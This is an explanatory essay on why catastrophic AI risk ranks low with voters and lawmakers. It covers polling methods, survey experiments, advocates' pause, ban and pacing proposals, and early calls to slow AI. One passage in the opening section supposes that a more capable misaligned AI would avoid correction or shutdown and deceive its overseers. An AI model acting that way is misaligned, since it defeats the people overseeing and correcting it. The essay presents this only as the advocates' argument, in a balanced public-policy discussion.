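# Why AI risk struggles for public and political attention, and how advocates have argued for slowing down

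## What advocates ask for, and how opinion is measured

In September 2026, 64% of American adults said artificial intelligence (AI) was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey that month, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI, as the country's top problem.

That gap matters to a loose group of researchers, AI company employees, legislators and campaigners who think advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. They want companies or governments to slow its development, or at least put it under binding rules, which requires public and political attention. Other people think the danger is overstated, or that slowing down would do more harm than good. Much of the argument about whether the advocates are making progress relies on opinion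 research, which is easy to misread.

### The worry and the sceptical reply

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The harm could come from people misusing a system, for instance to make a weapon, or from a system acting on its own. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the most severe form of catastrophic risk, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The two terms are not interchangeable. Someone who fears that an AI-assisted attack will kill ten million people is worried about catastrophic risk, but may think extinction is extremely unlikely.

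Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work, though campaigners' own wording varies. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology), Hardin (2026) defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The preamble to the statement Hardin was announcing, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all" instead. The difference matters for anyone drafting a law, because a system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed at a few would meet only the press release's definition.

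The argument for worry begins with several leading companies' stated intention to build superintelligence. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a method to guarantee that a trained system will pursue the goals its developers intended, particularly in situations the training did not cover. Researchers call this the alignment problem. People can notice and correct the fault in a weak system, but a system more capable than its overseers, with different goals, would have a reason to avoid correction, since being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. It might also be good enough at planning and deception to succeed. Competition makes the problem harder to fix, because a company that stops to check its work falls behind those that don't. Even a system that did exactly what its user wanted could be disastrous if the user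 wanted to cause harm.

Sceptics reply that this is a chain of guesses, and that a chain is only as likely as all its links together. Superintelligence may be much further off than the companies claim, or may not come from present methods at all. Being good at intellectual work does not by itself give a system a wish for power, and taking control of the world would also require resources, physical reach and a great many people failing to respond. A sceptic can accept that current systems make mistakes and break rules, and still expect engineers to find and fix such faults as they have in other technologies. Delay has victims too, if AI would have sped up the search for medical treatments. Nor is this a fringe position: Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, who themselves want stronger AI policy, concluded from earlier surveys that both experts and the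 general public consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely. (An unlikely catastrophe can still be worth a lot of effort to prevent, which is where the advocates usually come back in.)

### Pause, ban, pacing and mandatory standards

People who agree about the danger still ask for quite different things.

A pause stops some kind of development for a time. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

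A ban forbids a kind of system. In October 2025 the same institute published the statement that Hardin's press release describes, whose signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Medical tools, chatbots and everything else short of superintelligence would stay legal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety, used the word "moratorium" in a heading about the statement in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The confusion is understandable, since the prohibition could end if its conditions were met. But it has no end date and covers a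 whole class of system, so "ban" seems the fairest short label.

Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" refers to the most advanced systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the statement asked for preparation for future coordination, not a change of speed now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stressed that the employees had not called for a stop or a pause. Others have since used the word to call for immediate action. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026),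 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework at once, and to keep working together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability.

Mandatory standards allow development to continue, but only under binding safety rules. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which the research organisation GovAI submitted to the White House science office, gives a typical list. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks thoroughly, bring in outside experts to examine the models, follow shared guidelines on release and meet cybersecurity standards, and might one day need a licence. OpenAI has proposed a similar federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists its main duties as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency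 reports, third-party audits and a condition on government procurement, and warns that they depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. Standards may slow a developer that fails them, but they don't limit the pace of one that passes.

Campaigners and journalists often run these requests together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a report on the employees' letter, described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", as if the two were interchangeable. The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement is a more instructive example. By Hardin's account, 73% of respondents wanted robust regulation, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The first two figures add up to 137%, so at least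 37% of respondents must hold both views. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the poll as showing that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who want mandatory standards but no ban, and presumably people with no opinion.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) divided policies differently in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. "Soft" policies included slowing development without direct enforcement, while "strong" ones were immediate bans or broad prohibitions. Using American survey data from 2023, they found that perceived risk and trust in government predicted support for both kinds. The split is sensible for a study of trust, but a legally enforced six-month pause would be hard to classify because it is both temporary and compulsory.

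### Concern, salience and action

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when asked. Salience is how important they think the issue is compared with other issues. Support for a policy is different from both, because a person can back a law that they never think about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions mostly settle the policy, however many people would support regulation in a survey.

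How low AI ranks depends a good deal on the format of the question. Gallup asks people an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country and sorts their answers into categories, so somebody afraid of losing a job to AI might well be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs". If a pollster instead reads out a list and has people rate each item separately, they can call AI important without choosing it over other issues. With that method, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with Gallup's 1%. AI still ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy stood at 84%. Pollsters can also change their methods partway through a trend. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* tracker has listed all the issues in one question since June 2025, whereas before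 then respondents rated each issue first and then chose among those they had rated equally. A jump across that date could come from the change in the questionnaire.

Persuasion is a change in belief or policy preference caused by a message. Mobilisation is action taken on a belief, such as writing to a representative, voting, donating or protesting. Campaigners try to produce both through framing, which means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first. For example, a campaign against an AI company could open with extinction, jobs or the safety of children.

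People who would never list AI as a priority may still act when given a concrete choice about it. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI had come last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet in 41 local ballot contests over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, the side opposing development won 40. Those votes are weak evidence of fear of superintelligence, though, because the objections included electricity bills and water use.

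### What each kind of study can show

A poll records how a sample of people answer a question at one moment. A good sample gives a fair estimate of how the whole population would answer, but the poll can't show what would change anyone's mind. The September survey of 2,140 adults that Labow reported had a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. That margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, not the effect of question wording, which Gallup (2026) cautions in its methods note can bias the findings.

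Polls about AI often ask people whether they agree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. A question like "Do you agree that AI development should slow down until it is safe?" therefore counts these people along with those who actually want a slowdown. A pollster can check for this by asking a random half of the sample about the opposite statement. If large shares of both halves agree, some of that agreement is acquiescence.

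The other remedy is to make people choose between two opposed positions, but the result then depends heavily on what the pollster includes in each. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wants thorough testing but no further delay would probably have picked careful development, and so been counted among the headline's "go slow" voters.

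Polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. Labow's survey used a probability-based panel, for which the organisers select people at random and invite them. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026) drew on 1,559 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys. Pollsters choose and weight these respondents to match the population on traits like age and education. This often works well, but it cannot correct for traits they haven't measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias the results of a poll about AI.

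Campaigns also often use a MaxDiff test to choose between messages. Respondents see a small set of messages, pick the most and least compelling, and then do the same with further sets. The method is efficient because picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairings, and after enough sets the researcher can rank the whole list. But the ranking is relative, so it doesn't show how many people any of the messages would persuade. Respondents are also judging what sounds compelling, which is a poor guide to what would change their own views.

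In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so the campaign can see which phrases put them off. The groups are small and rarely representative, and the dial measures only their immediate reaction. People might turn the dial down at a frightening sentence but remember it for weeks.

To find out whether a message changes opinion, researchers have to measure opinion more than once or compare groups. A pre-post study puts the same questions to the same people before and after the message, often with no comparison group. The trouble is that answers drift for other reasons. The news moves on, people think harder about a question the second time, and some guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A survey experiment deals with much of this by assigning people at random to different messages. One group, the treated group, gets the message under test. The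 control group gets nothing, or something unrelated. If the researcher has measured everyone before and after, the simplest estimate of the message's effect is the average change in the treated group minus the average change in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = (\bar{T}_{\text{after}} - \bar{T}_{\text{before}}) - (\bar{C}_{\text{after}} - \bar{C}_{\text{before}})$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average answer in the treated group and $\bar{C}$ the average answer in the control group.

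In an invented example, a researcher asks 1,000 people how strongly they support a pause on AI development, from 0 to 10. A random 500 then watch a short film about extinction, the other 500 watch one about gardening, and everyone answers again a week later. During that week, newspapers report heavily on an accident involving AI. Support in the extinction group rises from 5.0 to 5.8. A pre-post study would include only this group and would find a gain of 0.8 points. But support in the gardening group also rises, from 5.1 to 5.9, so the estimated effect of the extinction film is (5.8 − 5.0) − (5.9 − 5.1), which is zero. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error would be about 0.25 points either way, so the film could still have had a small effect, but one well below 0.8.

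Random assignment also makes the use of opt-in panels less of a problem, because both groups come from the same pool. The effect is then real for those people, though it might be larger or smaller in the wider public. But an experiment cannot reproduce ordinary life, where people scroll past the film or hear an opponent's answer to it an hour later. People who choose a higher number on a scale also won't necessarily write to their representative.

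The effect may not last, either. Many survey experiments measure opinion within minutes of the message. Researchers who survey the same people again later often find that much of the change has gone, and in some experiments on political advertising it faded within a week or two. Only a follow-up survey can show whether the effect lasted, and even that is imperfect, because the people who drop out may be the ones the message bored or annoyed.

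## Why concern about AI rarely becomes a priority

### Where AI ranks

AI ranks low among public concerns outside the United States too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They give no percentages for this ranking, so it's hard to tell how far behind AI was. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so enthusiasm for the technology doesn't seem to explain its low ranking.

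In Gallup's (2026) monthly US survey, the category for the advancement of computers or technology reached 1% in April 2026 and stayed below half a percent in the other six months from January to July. In July that meant fewer than about six of the 1,200 people interviewed, while 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. People could give more than one answer, and the July answers add up to 133%, so the low figure for AI wasn't simply the result of people choosing one bigger worry. Even if everyone in the "Unemployment/Jobs" category had AI in mind, the two categories together would have stayed below 4%, because "Unemployment/Jobs" never rose above 3% in those months.

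Gallup's question probably suits AI badly, though, because it asks about the most important problem facing the country "today", and someone who expects a disaster in ten years could honestly name something else. Terrorism stood at 1% in July, as did the combined category for the environment, pollution and climate change. Climate campaigners have had decades to raise their issue, so AI's low score doesn't need an explanation specific to AI.

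When people rate issues one at a time, AI appears to be a middling concern for both parties' voters. In October 2026, Pew Research Center found that 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates for Congress called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. AI ranked ninth of 16 issues among the Democratic voters and twelfth among the Republican ones. Overall, 44% of voters called AI very important and 41% said the same of environment and climate policy, but the partisan gap on the environment was much wider, with 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters calling it very important.

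Some polls have ranked AI higher as an issue. According to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, which summarizes an NDTV World report, a September Emerson poll placed AI regulation immediately after immigration and gasoline prices among important issues. But EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Both accounts are second-hand, and they may not conflict, because an issue can rank just behind immigration and still be far behind the cost of living. The Emerson result is a reason not to treat Gallup's 1% as a complete measure of AI's salience.

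People can also become much more worried about an issue without ranking it higher as a problem. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Yet the technology category in Gallup's list of problems stayed at or below 1% from January to July.

Americans already ranked AI low among global risks before ChatGPT was released. In a survey published in 2019, respondents estimated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. They gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, while natural disasters were highest at 69%. AI also had the second-lowest score for impact, just above a failure to address climate change. However, a 45% estimate doesn't mean respondents dismissed the risk, and "harmful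 consequences" covers far more than catastrophe. Respondents also rated the importance of 13 problems in governing AI. Data privacy came first and a critical failure of an AI system came last, although the scores were close.

### Four psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues think that well-established features of human psychology make warnings of extinction less effective. Their evidence for these features comes from research on other subjects, such as advertising, cancer care and memory. They offer no experiment that tests whether any of these mechanisms reduces people's interest in AI risk, so their argument depends on the quality of the original findings and on how well those findings apply to AI.

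**Avoidance of thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people control their fear of death by maintaining their self-esteem and their faith in their culture's worldview. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and half about something neutral, like watching television. Everyone then rates two authors, one who praises their country and one who criticises it. Early researchers often found that the participants who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly.

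That finding has not held up well. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with more than 2,000 participants in total. They found practically no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. The dispute continues, but the effect is clearly less reliable than earlier studies suggested.

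Even a reliable effect would not fully explain why AI risk gets so little attention. The theory is that reminders of death make people defend what they already believe. Many people already distrust technology companies, so a reminder of death might make them more supportive of regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves raise a historical counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing both public opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear destruction was not remote to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases had lived through the Second World War. That may be right, but accepting it means giving up most of the case for death avoidance. A film about nuclear war is at least as strong a reminder of death as a warning about AI, so if viewers engaged with it anyway, something else must explain why people don't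 engage with AI risk.

**Underestimating exponential growth.** When something grows by a constant multiple, people tend to guess that it will grow by something closer to a constant amount. If a quantity doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

Suppose an AI system's ability on some measure doubles every four months, rising from 1 to 8 in the first year. A person who expects the same gain of 7 in each later year will predict 22 after three years, but the true figure is 512. Psychologists and economists have found this error many times, in number problems and in questions about savings and debt. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that educated people make it even when they know about it. This explanation has some of the firmest evidence of the four.

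One proposed explanation is that readers who lack a feel for compounding dismiss as unrealistic scenarios like *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. This is plausible but untested. It also assumes that the growth will continue, which many sceptics dispute. A reader who expects progress to level off may understand exponential growth and still find the scenario unrealistic.

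**Lack of personal reference points.** People remember information better when they connect it to themselves. In the standard experiment, participants answer a question about each adjective in a list. They later recall more of the words if the question was "Does this describe you?" than if it was about the word's meaning or sound. Researchers have reproduced this result many times. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people struggle to engage with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through anything like one. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments measured memory for words, and a person can remember a warning without believing it or acting on it.

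People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In one of the original experiments, people heard a list of names in which either the women or the men were more famous, and they tended to think the more famous sex had appeared more often. Later researchers have replicated this result more successfully than that of a companion experiment about the positions of letters in words. People have no real examples of AI takeover to recall, only fictional ones from films.

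Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low the whole time. A vivid case evidently drew people's attention, but search volume doesn't measure how likely people think a risk is. One burst of news also isn't enough to distinguish the effect of availability from the ordinary interest that a tragedy and a lawsuit would attract anyway.

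There is a more basic difficulty with the first of these explanations. By Trippenbach and colleagues' own account, around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People who had pushed the thought away would presumably be less willing to say so. (In a message test the foundation ran in October 2025, existential risk was the weakest of six themes, but a ranking of messages doesn't reveal the mechanism either.)

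They also suggest that many people see AI as one of several social and economic changes that are making life more pressured and less secure. This explanation seems to fit the rankings better and doesn't rely on any special psychology. Men and richer respondents were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes worried more. Someone who sees AI as part of these wider changes would probably name the cost of living or the government when a pollster asks for the country's biggest problem.

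### Why parties have left the issue alone

Voters also need somebody to offer them a choice. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI and automation hardly feature in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the US, even though earlier waves of technology caused serious unrest. To find out why, they ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers jobs and the economy, not catastrophic risk.

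In the control group, which read no political message, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject. They also knew little about the technology. When given three descriptions of how systems like ChatGPT work, 24% chose the right one, fewer than the third expected from random guessing.

Everyone else read a three-paragraph statement by a fictional politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, along with policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons, and could choose one of three matching petitions on the website Change.org. Compared with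 the control group, Battiston and colleagues found these changes, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is stronger than the last column supports. The reassuring and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The warning persuaded people but had no detectable effect on their willingness to sign, though judging by the precision of the other estimates, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 2.5 points. This result is discouraging for campaigners, but it isn't evidence that warnings backfire.

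The statements mostly moved people who had started out on the opposite side, whereas on a divisive issue one would expect people to respond to their own side's politicians and ignore the other's. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. Of the people who went on to sign a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party looking for an issue that divides voters has little reason to pick AI. Parties also can't yet tell who will gain and who will lose from AI, so they don't know whose votes they would be seeking.

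Battiston and colleagues add that traditional parties can't rely on their usual policies, because the statements didn't increase support for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies. Their own results are less clear. All three statements produced small but statistically significant increases in support for redistribution, and the increase for regulation was borderline significant. The stated willingness to sign a petition also deserves some caution, since about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign and only around 3% did. When the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

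The experiment is also two years old, and AI has had far more political attention since. Newer data are still broadly consistent with the idea that the parties' voters differ more in how strongly they feel than in which side they take. In October 2026, Pew asked voters how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres nearby. Among voters who backed Democrats, 75% disliked such leaders and 5% liked them. Among those who backed Republicans, 44% disliked them, 14% liked them and the rest were indifferent.

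### What lawmakers have time for

Lawmakers could take up an issue before their voters demand it, but most have neither the time nor the staff. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez held the meetings as a policy adviser for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence.

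An MP typically has three to five staff, she reports, and many of them work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. So few offices have anyone who can spend much time on AI. By her estimate, 80–85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly through using chatbots for small tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. An office with that impression of AI seems unlikely to make time for superintelligence.

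García Martínez found lawmakers more willing to engage when they could see that an issue mattered to their constituents, so she brought polls and newspaper articles to meetings. When AI risk is a low priority for voters, it is therefore harder for advocates to get lawmakers' attention as well.

A lawmaker who accepts the warning may still not know what to do with it. An MP's office can write a letter for a constituent with a housing problem, but there is no similar step for extinction risk, and a backbencher can't negotiate an international agreement or set up a regulator. Some of the people García Martínez met were defeatist, asking how governments that couldn't even get videos of suicides taken off the internet would manage something as powerful as AI. Another assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Both views leave the lawmaker with nothing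 to do. García Martínez also notes that politicians have to defend their positions in their own words and are reluctant to speak on a subject they can't easily explain.

Her account is limited evidence because she was there to win support for a campaign and met only lawmakers who had agreed to a briefing on AI risk. Those who declined may have been even less interested, or may already have had better-informed staff. But the staffing figures don't depend on her view of AI, and staffing at those levels would hold back a campaign on any unfamiliar technical subject.

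AI companies have easier access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author reviewed UK government disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. They counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the figures were 314 and zero.

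The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They also concede that the comparison isn't like for like, because ControlAI held most of its 160 or more meetings with backbench MPs and peers, while companies concentrated on ministers. Their count is a minimum because it leaves out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. They accept that ministers are supposed to meet companies, and that such meetings don't by themselves amount to undue influence.

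The 530 to 1 ratio compares more than 50 organisations with a single small one. A better measure of the balance is the ratio of all industry voices to all others in the department's AI meetings, which is 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. These figures don't quite match, since 314 to 28 would be about 11 to 1, so some meetings may have been classified differently. Many of the meetings may have been about investment or skills, with nobody arguing against safety rules. Even so, a minister who learns about AI mainly from these meetings will hear a lot about its benefits. In the US, companies and investors can also fund super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

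Some advocates partly blame their own side, arguing that AI governance has too many researchers and too few people to take the research to politicians, so good proposals go unread. The UK figures are consistent with this, as lgonza and the co-author put ControlAI's parliamentary team at about three full-time staff. But one organisation's headcount can't establish the right ratio for a whole field, and more advocates would not help much if the policies weren't ready. For instance, somebody still has to work out how a government would verify that a foreign laboratory had slowed down.

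### Whether the low ranking is reasonable

Trippenbach and colleagues look for psychological barriers because they think the warnings are sound. They write that logical analysis and leading experts both support the view that AI poses existential risks. Anyone who doubts this has much less to explain, since the public may have heard the warnings, found them unconvincing and moved on.

Most people can't assess the technical arguments, so they have to rely on experts, and the experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for research that underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun has ridiculed the idea, so an outsider can't settle the question by comparing their credentials.

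Forecasts of AI catastrophe are also hard to use. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no comparable record exists for superintelligence. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well below 1% to near certainty, and they depend on judgement about how a chain of unprecedented events would unfold. When estimates differ this much, it isn't obviously a mistake to focus on problems that are already visible.

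Warnings about AI also meet suspicion because some come from the people building it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lawmakers sometimes told García Martínez that such executives were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment, which she calls "a fair concern". She replies that Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about it, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly.

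This is a good answer to the claim that everyone who warns is selling something. It is a weaker answer to the doubts raised by the executives' own conduct. If a company's leaders say their product might kill everyone and then keep building it, a listener may well conclude that they don't fully believe it. The leaders usually say that less careful competitors would build it anyway. The public was already wary of AI developers. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% of respondents thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

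Advocates argue persuasively that a large enough danger deserves attention even when it is uncertain. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals, on average, 80 million deaths. Sceptics question the 1%. If nobody can explain why the figure isn't 0.001%, they see little value in the calculation, and the same reasoning could justify prioritising almost any imaginable catastrophe. Both sides can be rational, since they disagree mostly about evidence.

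A voter could fully accept the advocates' view and still sensibly vote on other issues. If neither candidate has said anything about superintelligence, or both have said much the same, then even a voter who thinks it is the greatest danger in the world should choose between them on something else, such as healthcare or taxes. Learning more about AI also takes time, and one person's vote will almost never decide the result.

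I think this explains a good deal of the gap, including some of what looks like apathy in the polls. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same pattern appears with job losses. Most of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce employment, and they didn't need warnings about extinction to expect it. The psychological explanations don't fit job losses well either, since losing a job is within ordinary experience and doesn't remind people of their own death. Parties that offer no choice on AI and more immediate problems that take priority over it would account for both cases.

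The explanations lead to different predictions. If people discount the warnings because the evidence is thin, they should take more interest when the evidence improves, for example after a serious incident or a clear shift in expert opinion. If they are avoiding the thought of death, stronger evidence of danger should make them avoid the subject more.

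## The first public calls to slow down, 2022 to 2023

Before 2023, parties and voters had little to respond to, because the people most worried about AI rarely asked anyone to slow it down. Most of them did technical research or gave private advice. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game", in which advocates took jobs at AI laboratories, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there.

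### Why so few people asked

Many AI safety researchers counted the people building AI as friends. In an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine oil companies and Greenpeace as parts of one "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties. He wrote that AI worked like this because two of the biggest safety teams were at OpenAI and DeepMind, the two biggest companies developing AI. A safety researcher who campaigned against the labs would be attacking friends and might also lose the goodwill needed to get safety methods adopted.

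Others thought a campaign was bound to fail. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected politicians, voters and businesses to reject regulation that slowed research, because they like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected the attempt to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Many advocates disliked that label because they admired what technology had done for humanity, and some hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives.

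Some advocates also feared that a public campaign would make AI a partisan issue in the US, as climate change had become. That fear has lasted. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing while "beat China" sounds right-wing, so a campaign can become associated with a party even if its organizers don't intend it.

In a 2023 online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, an organiser of a volunteer education project recalled that the field's leading thinkers had very little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach a broad audience. Other participants defended the old priorities, arguing that the field had been tiny and that most people cared far more about the economy and health care, with no sign that this would change. One researcher at an industry lab had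 expected AI risk to become mainstream eventually, but not so suddenly, and wished that advocates had prepared "huge asks" in advance.

### Katja Grace's case for trying

Katja Grace led AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers and studies the history of technology. She published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her main complaint was that people who had spent years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence thought it hopelessly ambitious to ask other people not to build a dangerous one.

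She used "slowing down" broadly, to include reducing the overall speed of progress, moving money and researchers to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. Her most concrete evidence was a list of valuable technologies that societies had held back out of concern about safety or ethics. It includes:

- nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering
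- genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population
- human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos
- vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says killed 500,000 people a year while US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s
- recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms, on which scientists organised their own moratorium in the 1970s before agreeing research guidelines at the Asilomar conference.

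The human genetics cases seem the most useful. Countries with very different cultures avoided this work without signing a treaty, although the work might have made them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. That counts against the idea that someone will always build whatever is profitable. The other examples are harder to use. An opponent could cite the strep vaccine as a warning about the harm excessive caution does, and while many countries stopped building nuclear power stations, countries with nuclear weapons kept building them. The list also leaves out failed attempts at restraint, so it shows that restraint is possible but not how often it works.

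Grace argued that coordination needn't take a world government. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, for example, because nearly everyone knows that it's a bad idea. If AI would probably kill the people who built it, good information could do much of the work. She also thought that a delay of even a couple of years would be valuable, because safety research would continue and both geopolitics and public opinion can change quickly. Regulators wouldn't need to understand AI very well either, since ignorant rules slow industries down all the time. (She also built some simple models of a race against a rival, in which going faster was often the wrong move.)

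Several of the objections were good. Some readers replied that AI isn't like sand, because each slightly better system is useful and almost certainly won't kill anyone. If a fatal threshold exists, nobody knows where it is, so every developer has a reason to take the next step. Others worried that clumsy rules would mostly bind the careful companies. A delay might also lead to a sudden jump when it ends, which researchers call an overhang. Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year. If a law freezes the size of training runs for two years, companies can train with four times as much computing power on the day it lapses, and society gets less time to adjust to each improvement. So some people wanted to prepare for a slowdown but save it until AI was more dangerous, when extra time would be more valuable and the evidence might persuade more people.

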